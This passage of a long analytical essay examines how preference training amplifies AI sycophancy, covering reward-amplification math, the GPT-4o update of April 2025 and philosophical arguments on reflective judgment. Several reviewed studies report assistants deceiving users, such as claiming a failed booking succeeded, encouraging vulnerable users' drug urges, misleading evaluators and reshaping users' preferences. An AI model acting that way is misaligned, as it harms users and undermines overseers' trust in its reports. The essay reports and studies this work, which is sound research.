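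The conversations were also mostly unlike the one about the sister. Homework made up 69% of them, and personal relationships were among the least common topics. Participants who explained why they had changed their minds about an answer often said they had learned something new about it. The one who had emailed colleagues about a workplace policy revised a rating after learning that the policy no longer existed. Another followed an AI-written recipe and found it confusing and the meal smaller than expected, though that conversation wasn't among those rated in the study. The clearest case of someone reconsidering without new facts is the participant who noticed how readily the chatbot approved of everything, and who partly credited the study's constant questions for noticing.

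The study is a useful proof of concept. It shows that developers can use a few pop-ups to ask people again in daily life, and that the second answer is often different. It can't show how often people in general would reverse a preference for flattery.

It wouldn't be hard to design a study that could show whether people revise their ratings. Researchers would show users a flattering answer and a franker one side by side, as companies already do, and record which they prefer. Two days later, they would ask some users simply to choose again and others to think the matter over first. The rest would choose again once they knew how things had turned out. Switching in the first group would show how much people's choices drift anyway. Any extra switching would be due to reflection in the second group and mostly to new information in the third. With a few thousand users, the study could detect even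 a modest shift, such as the change from 55% to 35% in the example of the sister.

So far, the evidence for premise 2 comes from studies that each capture only part of this.

| Study | What it compares | Delay | What the results reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Single ratings of different conversations, with and without signs of regret or false belief | Unknown | Partly new information, because some users had seen the outcome, but no one's change of mind |
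| Kirk and colleagues | The same people's ratings of new conversations with a friendly or cold chatbot | 20 sessions in four weeks | Habituation |
| Akbulut and colleagues | The same people's ratings of new conversations about relationships | Five days | Growing familiarity, with no sign of habituation |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Well-being and advice-following after personal advice or a chat about hobbies | Two to three weeks | Outcomes, without a second rating |
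| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | The same people's ratings of the same conversations | 44 hours on average | Mostly new information, with some reflection and probably some noise |

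## How training magnifies a bias in the ratings

When two answers are otherwise equal, people pick the more agreeable one slightly more than half the time. Training can magnify this bias because it pushes the assistant toward whichever answer scores higher, rather than matching how often raters chose each one. An answer that scores only slightly higher can almost completely replace the other, whereas an assistant that copied raters' choices would become only slightly more agreeable.

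Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training magnifies a bias in the ratings. Their examples concern false beliefs, such as the idea that muscle turns into fat if you don't exercise, but the same math applies to praise for an angry message or to any other feature that raters favor.

### From 55% to 88%

RLHF weighs the reward for high-scoring answers against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training balances the two perfectly, the probability that the assistant writes a particular answer y becomes

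p_new(y) = p_old(y) · e^(k · r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the answer's reward, and k is the optimization pressure, or how strongly training pushes the assistant toward high-reward answers. A weaker penalty means a higher k. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Training thus multiplies each answer's old probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the assistant at first writes Answer A, the sharpened message to the sister, half the time and Answer B the other half. Raters prefer A 55 to 45, which gives A a reward lead of 0.20. After training, the odds of A against B are e^(0.20k), or (55/45)^k.

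| Optimization pressure | A's share if raters split 55 to 45 | A's share if raters split 35 to 65 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| k = 1 | 55% | 35% |
| k = 5 | 73% | 4% |
| k = 10 | 88% | 0.2% |

At k = 1, the assistant reproduces the raters' split. At higher values, it exaggerates the split, and the 45 people who preferred B have less and less influence. The values of k are only illustrative, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling k.

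The right-hand column uses the split from the earlier example after 20 of the 100 raters switch from A to B a day later. At k = 10, an assistant trained on the original ratings usually writes A, while one trained on the revised ratings almost never does. So the choice of which ratings to train on can matter a great deal even if only a minority of users revise theirs.

Best-of-N sampling can exaggerate small differences even more, because it picks the highest-scoring draft however small its lead. If every version of A scored just 0.01 above every version of B, picking the best of four drafts would produce A 94% of the time. In practice the scores overlap, which reduces the effect.

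### When agreement rises and when it falls

An assistant can answer in thousands of ways, some of them agreeable and some not. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when agreement and the weight e^(k · r) are positively correlated among the answers the starting model would write. If each answer either agrees with the user or doesn't, the change in the share of agreeing answers is

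change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share at the start, m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ is the average weight of the others. In the sister example at k = 5, with B's reward set to zero, m₁ is about 2.73, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.86. The change is 0.25 × 1.73 / 1.86 ≈ 0.23, which takes A from 50% to 73%.

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks toward zero when the starting model nearly always or nearly never agrees. If the model writes A only 1% of the time, a pressure of 10 raises that to about 7%, and if it never writes A, the pressure has no effect. A model that doesn't change its factual claims to match the user's beliefs is therefore fairly safe from this effect. The effect also vanishes when m₁ equals m₀, and it reverses when the other answers have the higher average weight.

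At high pressure, a few extreme scores can decide the outcome. In an example adapted from the paper, half of the starting answers agree with the user, and each scores 1. The other half correct the user. Of these, 99 in 100 score 0, and one in 100 is excellent and scores 3. Agreement rises from 50% to about 70% at k = 1, then drops to about 20% at k = 3, because the excellent corrections now carry most of the weight. Rare flattery with a very high score could instead increase agreement.

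The reward lead comes only from how raters judge mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits their choices, the lead equals the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over those pairs, where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer.

This is an average of log-odds, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose nine in ten of the agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 57% of the time, while the rest gush and win only 5% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 52% of comparisons but have a slightly lower average reward than corrections. Very weak training would make agreement a little rarer. At k = 5, however, the gushing answers have practically disappeared and tactful agreement has grown from 45% to 79% of all answers, so raters who punish obvious flattery can still train an assistant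 to flatter more subtly.

Shapira and colleagues derive these results for an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models make mistakes that an assistant can learn to exploit, so the actual drift may be larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

### Which answers real reward models favor

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often existing reward models favor agreement. They added a user's wrong guess to factual questions, or had the user challenge the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user's view and 64 that were accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

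These reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so on most prompts they scored truthful answers higher. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling on answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

The two sets of answers differed in style as well as in agreement, so an encouraging tone may explain part of the score gap. The reward models also had at most about seven billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. The Claude reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers as N grew.

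Whether a reward model favors agreement depends on who rated the answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how much each answer in three preference datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. The two answers being compared were often equally agreeable. When they differed, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dataset, but only about 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right.

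The worrying cases are those where the user makes an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In these cases, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, they preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. The Chatbot Arena gap means that the more agreeable answer won at least 62% of the pairs in which the answers differed in agreeableness. If a model initially gave both kinds of answer equally often, training on that preference with a pressure of 5 would make it give the more agreeable one about 92% of the time.

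Chatbot Arena's raters are real users voting on answers to their own questions, whereas the crowdworkers behind Anthropic's dataset played the part of users. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that ratings would be more sycophantic if the person who wrote the prompt also rated the answers, since that person is likely to share any misconception in it. The Arena result fits this conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the datasets differ in too many other ways. The result also fits the idea that a user in the middle of a quarrel would rate answer A higher than a calm contractor would.

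### A penalty for agreement

If training adds too much weight to agreement, developers could subtract some. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief by

λ = max(0, (1/k) · ln(m₁ / m₀))

In the sister example, m₁ / m₀ is e^(0.20k), so λ is 0.20 at any pressure. The penalty exactly cancels A's lead, and A stays at 50%. If agreement already has the lower average weight, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. The researchers prove that this penalty changes the trained assistant the least of all the ways to stop agreement from rising. It doesn't change the ranking among agreeing answers, so a clear one still ranks above a muddled one.

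They didn't test the penalty in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

The penalty requires a detector that can tell when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. An answer can endorse a belief just by leaving out the facts against it. Training against an imperfect detector also teaches the assistant to agree in ways the detector misses. For the message to the sister, there is no answer key to establish which view of the quarrel is false. The penalty also only prevents flattery from increasing, so an assistant that flattered half of its users before training would still flatter half of them afterward.

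Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that replacing human raters with an AI judge can introduce a similar bias. They looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers, and wrote grading rules that either emphasized or suppressed each one. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often under the emphasizing rules. Values chosen at random, by contrast, had effects in both directions.

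### Training on feedback from users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant on feedback from simulated users. One language model played the assistant, another played the user and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers retrained the assistant on those ratings over several rounds.

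In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveler would eventually find out, but only after giving the rating. Liang and colleagues found a related pattern in shopping advice, where training raised users' satisfaction while the real value of their purchases fell.

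In another setting, users discussed urges, such as the urge to take drugs. The researchers made a minority of these users "gameable," which meant that the users rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

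Shapira and colleagues' formula helps explain this result. The reweighting happens separately for each prompt, so if the prompt reveals what kind of person is asking, the good ratings from the other 98% of users don't protect the vulnerable 2%. The problem would barely show up in an average over all users. It also didn't show up in standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, where the assistant scored no worse after training with 2% gameable users than before.

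The usual remedies worked only partly. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, it had little effect on the harmful advice. In the booking setting, an AI filter that removed problematic conversations stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

No real users took part, and the researchers decided in advance what gameable users would reward, so the study can't show how common such users are. It does show that training can change a model's behavior in response to them even when they are uncommon.

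In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check each answer or ten minutes to check each program. After RLHF, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, though it was hardly more likely to be correct. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%, and the share of incorrect answers they accepted rose from 47% to 70% in one version of the question task.

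These results now look doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. Carroll is unlikely to be hostile to the general idea, having co-led the study with simulated users. The reviewers describe their own evidence as partial in the blog version of the critique, so RLHF may still teach models to mislead evaluators in this way, but the 2024 numbers are not good evidence that it does.

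The best evidence from real users comes from Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's assistant partly on a reward model that predicted heart reactions. They tested three versions, which differed only in the weight on hearts, on at least a million live prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
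| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 1.28 hearts per 1,000 messages instead of 1. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the assistant's tone became more cheerful. The helpfulness score came from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' judgments.

The goodbyes show how training can magnify a correlation in the ratings. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The assistant with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations early, sometimes saying goodbye several times in a row to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked only about half as many follow-up questions. Users hadn't shown that they wanted shorter conversations, but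 training favored goodbyes because they were correlated with hearts.

Han and colleagues thought the version with the smaller weight struck a healthy balance. Their experiment shows that ratings from a live product can change an assistant's behavior considerably. Nobody asked users whether they would reject the extra cheerfulness on reflection, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have.

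### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and started withdrawing it four days later. The company said the new version had flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

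The company hasn't published the weights, but invented numbers show how a modest change in them could switch the higher total reward from B to A. Suppose the primary signal scores B above A by 0.3, while the thumbs signal scores A above B by 1.1, which corresponds to a 75 to 25 split. If thumbs make up 10% of the total reward, B leads by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.16. If they make up 30%, A leads by 0.3 × 1.1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.12. At k = 10, starting from an even split, the assistant would write A 17% of the time in the first case and 77% in the second.

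Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

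The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing HH was a kind of best-of-N selection, this time among whole models, so users' immediate reactions influenced the update twice, once in training and again in the choice of which version to release.

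The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's behavior had set up a Slack channel before the release to discuss sycophancy in HH.

Unsurprisingly, the ratings didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups in the A/B test, so a flaw that raised ratings in training would look like an improvement in the test. Retention was also an imperfect measure. A company spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, but people also return for comfort or out of habit. Both measures were averages, so many mildly pleased users could hide a smaller number who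 were badly served or intensely annoyed.

Yet complaints began almost as soon as everyone had the update, probably in part because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If only one in 1,000 objected, that would be half a million people. The Times describes the critics as OpenAI's "most vocal users," who may not resemble the people in the A/B test.

People could also compare the responses they received. Praise for a business plan is harder to believe when the chatbot has also told another user that their mockingly proposed "soggy cereal cafe" has potential. Users in an A/B test can't make this comparison because each person rates only their own conversations.

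*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who reacted to sycophancy by no longer conversing with ChatGPT and using it only for practical tasks. One user quoted in the study wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

The people who hated the update may have been mostly different from those who had given HH a thumbs-up, so the backlash doesn't prove that the people who liked it changed their minds. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 that August, other users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

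The update also changed several things at once, so it was not a controlled experiment. Memory, for example, may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI says memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models. Still, according to the Times, the teams that examined HH concluded that its training had put too much weight on conversations that users liked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI likewise blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

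The withdrawal didn't completely solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a March version known as GG, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic.

### Sycophancy from other stages of training

If ratings were the main source of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train them on preference data. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. They tested whether each version dropped a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and flattered people who asked for personal advice.

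Three models and three tests gave nine comparisons. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of them, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Across all nine, sycophancy rose by about 0.3 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the previous stage, in which models learn from example conversations. On the personal-advice test, that stage had raised scores from 41–53% to 75–84%.

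This is strong evidence that preference data doesn't cause all sycophancy, but it fits Shapira and colleagues' theory quite well. The theory predicts an increase in sycophancy only where the reward favors agreement, and they found that it did so on a minority of prompts. The three open models also learned from published datasets, whereas OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users.

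Old ratings may also influence the example conversations. OpenAI says its examples are ideal answers written by people or existing models. If an existing model learned to flatter from ratings, its answers could pass the habit on to a new model before that model's own preference training begins. Comparing the training stages of a single model wouldn't reveal this influence.

The answer also depends on which kind of sycophancy a study measures. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Even models trained only to continue text shifted toward an answer suggested in the prompt, and they shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept their answers when told only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right,"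 while every version with further training gave in more often.

Yang and colleagues found that models at the text-continuation stage often gave in to pushback. Their much stronger pushback, which escalated from a simple objection to one with citations, may explain the difference. Yao and colleagues' finding doesn't isolate the effect of ratings either, because the further training included example conversations.

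Premise 3, that training magnifies a preference for agreement, therefore holds when the reward model has learned that preference, the starting model sometimes agrees, and no other reward outweighs it. Better ratings could stop training from adding to an assistant's sycophancy, and strong enough training against sycophancy could reduce it. But developers would also need to check the example conversations, since a model can learn to flatter from those before anyone has rated its answers.

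## Whether reflective judgment deserves more weight

Even if users only slightly prefer Answer A, training can produce an assistant that writes it almost every time. This isn't obviously a failure if the user's judgment the next morning is no better than the rating they gave at midnight, since the assistant is giving people what they chose. Premise 4 is that the reflective judgment should guide training when the two conflict. Philosophers have defended similar claims for decades, but mostly about hypothetical people who know far more than anyone ever will. Developers can only consult ordinary people who have slept on it, so a defense of Premise 4 has to cover their judgments too.

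### The case for the better-informed self

The argument starts with simple mistakes, like that of Harsanyi's patient who asks for a medicine that won't work. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Fred wants a diamond but asks for the wrong box. A user who wants their sister to listen may be making the same kind of mistake when they pick the sharper message because it seems likely to work.

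People can also want things for bad reasons. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts without anyone pressing them toward a conclusion. Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational and those that fade as irrational. Someone who hates apologizing because a parent used to mock them for it might lose the aversion after repeatedly picturing how adults usually respond to an apology.

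A well-informed person may need different things from an uninformed one, though. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) deals with this by treating the informed self as an adviser. Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill, craves milk because he doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, whatever the informed Lonnie wanted for himself. Similarly, a fully informed version of our user would already know who has a right to the mother's house, but would want the actual user to check before writing about it.

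David Lewis added second-order preferences in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). On his view, something is a value if we would want to want it after imagining as fully as possible what it would be like. He accepted that different people might end up with different values.

Yudkowsky applied ideas like these to a future superintelligent AI, proposing that it should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition," roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He also named three factors that can make predictions of what people would want unreliable. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the actual person, *spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, and *muddle* is how far it contradicts itself. A correction about the mother's house has a short distance, because the user would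 accept it as soon as they saw the law.

If full information matters because it removes mistakes, some information should remove some of them. An argument for trusting an all-knowing adviser needs this assumption to apply to a person thinking things over at breakfast, but the assumption doesn't always hold. A user might learn overnight that the sister told their mother about the quarrel, but not that she did so to ask how to make peace. The user would then know more than before but be more likely to misjudge the sister's motive.

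### Whether anyone could know everything relevant

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that one mind could hold all the information these theories require. To compare two lives, the adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside. But for some Amish people, not knowing the alternatives well is part of what their life is like, and an adviser who remembers dozens of other lives can't experience it that way. The adviser could try each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end, but the final verdict might then depend on how the memories came back or which life came first.

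Connie Rosati adds in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that so much experience would change the adviser's personality. The actual person might reasonably ask why this stranger's opinion should settle what is good for them.

Carlsmith illustrates the worry by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world is one of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, for reasons the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand. It insists creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It is hard to say whether the ordinary Carlsmith should believe this being.

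A defender of premise 4 can reply that chat answers rarely require anyone to compare whole lives. The user needs to know only a few things about the sister, her likely reaction and the law. With this reply, the defender gives up on a complete theory of what is good for people but keeps a useful way to find errors.

The order problem remains on a smaller scale. A user who rereads the sister's insults and then remembers how she drove them to the hospital may feel more forgiving than one who remembers the drive first. Developers could test for this by varying the order of their questions. The order wouldn't matter much if people preferred B either way, but if it decided the answer, developers would learn more about the effect of their questions than about what users want.

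### Choosing among idealized selves

Different ways of improving a person produce different people, so somebody has to choose between them. Carlsmith considers letting the actual person choose, but that person may want both more empathy and more willpower, and can be wrong about how to improve, as they can about other things. Letting the improved person choose is circular, like using the best voting method to decide which voting method is best. The improved person's approval of the process that produced them is also weak evidence that the process was good, because someone turned into an egoist by a novel would approve of the novel too.

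Any process of reflection could also contain an error that a further check would catch. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, and asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies instead.

His reply to this problem is to look for agreement. Hardly any plausible version of a person would devote their life to eating bricks, even if the versions disagree about nearly everything else. A calmer version of the user, a kinder one, a braver one and one who knows the sister's side might all reject the message as drafted, even if the braver one would still send a frank letter and the kinder one would send flowers. Their agreement is a good reason for the assistant not to polish the draft, but the assistant can't work out from it what to write instead.

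Yudkowsky builds this difference into his proposal. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks an AI should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have but shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake. On his view, a distant self's order to take a particular action needs much stronger support than a warning against one.

Developers make a value judgment when they choose which versions of a user to consult. They also make one when they train only on immediate ratings, because that counts only the user's view at the time of rating. The objection therefore counts against claims that reflection gives a uniquely correct answer, but it doesn't favor the first rating.

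### Whether there is a rational self underneath the errors

Economists have had a similar argument about how to help people whose choices are inconsistent. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show which price was the mistake.

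Many behavioral economists use "preference purification," working out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, attention or self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each of us. Psychology explains the errors, but nobody has explained how this inner agent forms its preferences or why they would be consistent.

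They illustrate the problem with Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake is. If those facts don't settle whether health or enjoyment matters more, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference for an economist to recover.

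Some chat ratings are probably like this. A user who likes whichever of two polite apologies appears first may have no deeper preference between them. But Infante and colleagues accept that other choices are mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. Choosing a message that relies on a false claim about the mother's house is closer to that kind of mistake.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize the work of the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her, and regrets them as soon as they end. Her other attitudes are enough to show that the binges go against what she wants. In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

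Hausman's example works because so many of the woman's attitudes agree, and developers could look for the same pattern in users. If a user has a standing instruction against flattery, prefers B when calm and later apologizes to the sister, developers have good evidence for B without needing a theory of a hidden self. That evidence is much stronger than a single change of mind.

### Throwing out only the mistaken choices

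*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) offers a more cautious method that doesn't try to reconstruct hidden preferences. One option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available, whatever the circumstances. Economists can then discard "suspect" choices, those made when something impaired the person's ability to take in information, process it or carry out a plan.

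In the earlier example, 55 of the 100 users chose A at midnight, and 20 of those switched to B the next day. Under this rule, A is better for the 35 who chose it both times, and B is better for the 45 who chose it both times. The rule gives no answer for the 20 who switched. Training only on the 80 consistent users would give B a reward lead of ln(45/35) ≈ 0.25, although the developer hasn't decided whether the next-day choices deserve more weight than the midnight ones.

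Suppose the developer then finds that 12 of the 20 users had believed a false claim in answer A. Their midnight choices are suspect, so the developer can discard those choices and count the 12 as preferring B. The other eight cases remain undecided.

A false belief clearly counts as an impairment, but present bias is less clear, because a present-biased user may know exactly how much trouble the message will cause. Saying that this user failed to carry out a plan assumes that the plan was what they really wanted. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes how economists work out what is good for people whose choices vary with context. They have to assume either that a person's true preferences don't vary in this way or that the person's own choices have authority. Premise 4 needs a further reason to trust the user's judgment when they made the plan.

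### Whether the later self is wiser

Time may reduce one bias and introduce another. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Kivetz and Keinan asked people to recall a choice between work and pleasure from either the previous week or five years earlier. For recent choices, people who had picked pleasure tended to have more regret than those who had picked work. For older choices, the pattern was reversed. Kivetz and Keinan found that guilt about indulgence fades with time, while the feeling of having missed out grows.

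What users would say later may depend on when they are asked. Someone who decides not to send an angry message to their sister may be relieved the next day but wish five years later that they had stood up to her. The later judgment isn't automatically right. Someone who regrets, years later, that they studied through a holiday may have forgotten how close they came to failing the exam.

Memory also distorts how people judge experiences. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people kept a hand in for 30 seconds longer, during which the water warmed by one degree but stayed unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one. They remembered how it ended and gave little weight to the extra discomfort. A user looking back on a long chat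 might similarly forgive an hour of bad advice because the assistant was kind at the end.

Thinking hard about something can make it seem more important. Infante and colleagues cite research showing that people's judgments of their life satisfaction depend on what they happen to be thinking about. A survey that asks users to reflect on flattery might make them care about it more than they otherwise would.

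These findings show that a judgment doesn't deserve more weight just because it came later. They don't show that first impressions are better, since those can be biased too. A later judgment deserves extra trust when the user can point to something they missed, such as a false statement or the sister's side of the story. If the user can only say "I just feel bad about it now", the change might come from wisdom or from a passing mood.

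### When the assistant shapes the person who judges it

An assistant can also shape the user's later judgment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. In training, the assistant learned to maximize her future satisfaction. It soothes her worries about her health because it finds that this works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

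They make the problem precise with a model in which a person's preferences can change during the interaction. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but once he believes, he rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total after three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI gains by influencing him. If it uses only Bob's final view, it gains after even one step, because the converted Bob gives +100 to the exposure that converted him.

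Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what an AI should aim at when people's preferences change. Six of them show the trade-offs.

| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing someone can pay off through their later approval |
| The person at the end | Any change that ends in approval looks good |
| The person at the start | The AI may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
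| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't aim to improve on that path |
| One version of the person picked as correct, as in coherent extrapolated volition | Somebody has to pick the version |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

They think standard RLHF resembles the second row, since raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. Asking a month later would give the assistant more time to persuade them, but the delay can also expose bad influence. In another of their examples, clickbait attracts attention at first but later loses a website its users' trust, and only a system that looks further ahead would learn to avoid this. A delay is therefore most useful when users learn from the world in the meantime, and least useful when they mostly hear from the assistant.

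The formal model can't distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a change we would welcome. For example, Bob might hate running until someone gets him to take it up.

Kanwal and Tran run into the same difficulty with their definition of reflective endorsement. They judge the whole interaction by the preferences the person has at its end:

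D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's final preferences, and D measures how strongly that person would rather have had some available alternative. The interaction passes if D is no more than a small tolerance ε, as it easily would be for the converted Bob.

They respond by adding other requirements. One limits how far an assistant may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have been. Suppose a user's warmth toward the sister would have stayed at 60 out of 100 for three weeks without the assistant, but falls to 58, 54 and then 48 with it. The gaps are 2, 6 and 12, which add up to 20. If the limit is 15, the assistant fails this requirement, however happy the user is with it.

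But an assistant that raised the user's warmth to 62, 66 and 72 would fail by the same amount. Another requirement is that the assistant not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences. This would distinguish the two assistants if the first had misled the user about the sister, but not if both had told the truth and emphasized different parts of it. Kanwal and Tran accept that their requirements involve moral choices. They also say that comparing people with how they would have been without the AI is the wrong test in cases such as addiction or violence, where leaving someone alone may do harm.

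### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some people defended a flattering assistant, GPT-4o, after months of thought. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users within days because users protested. When OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026, users campaigned against that too, under the slogan "#keep4o".

OpenAI said the users who had wanted GPT-4o back preferred its warmth and conversational style, and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. Others described GPT-4o as a companion, or said it helped them cope with loneliness or trauma. Many objected to a company deciding which attachments were good for them.

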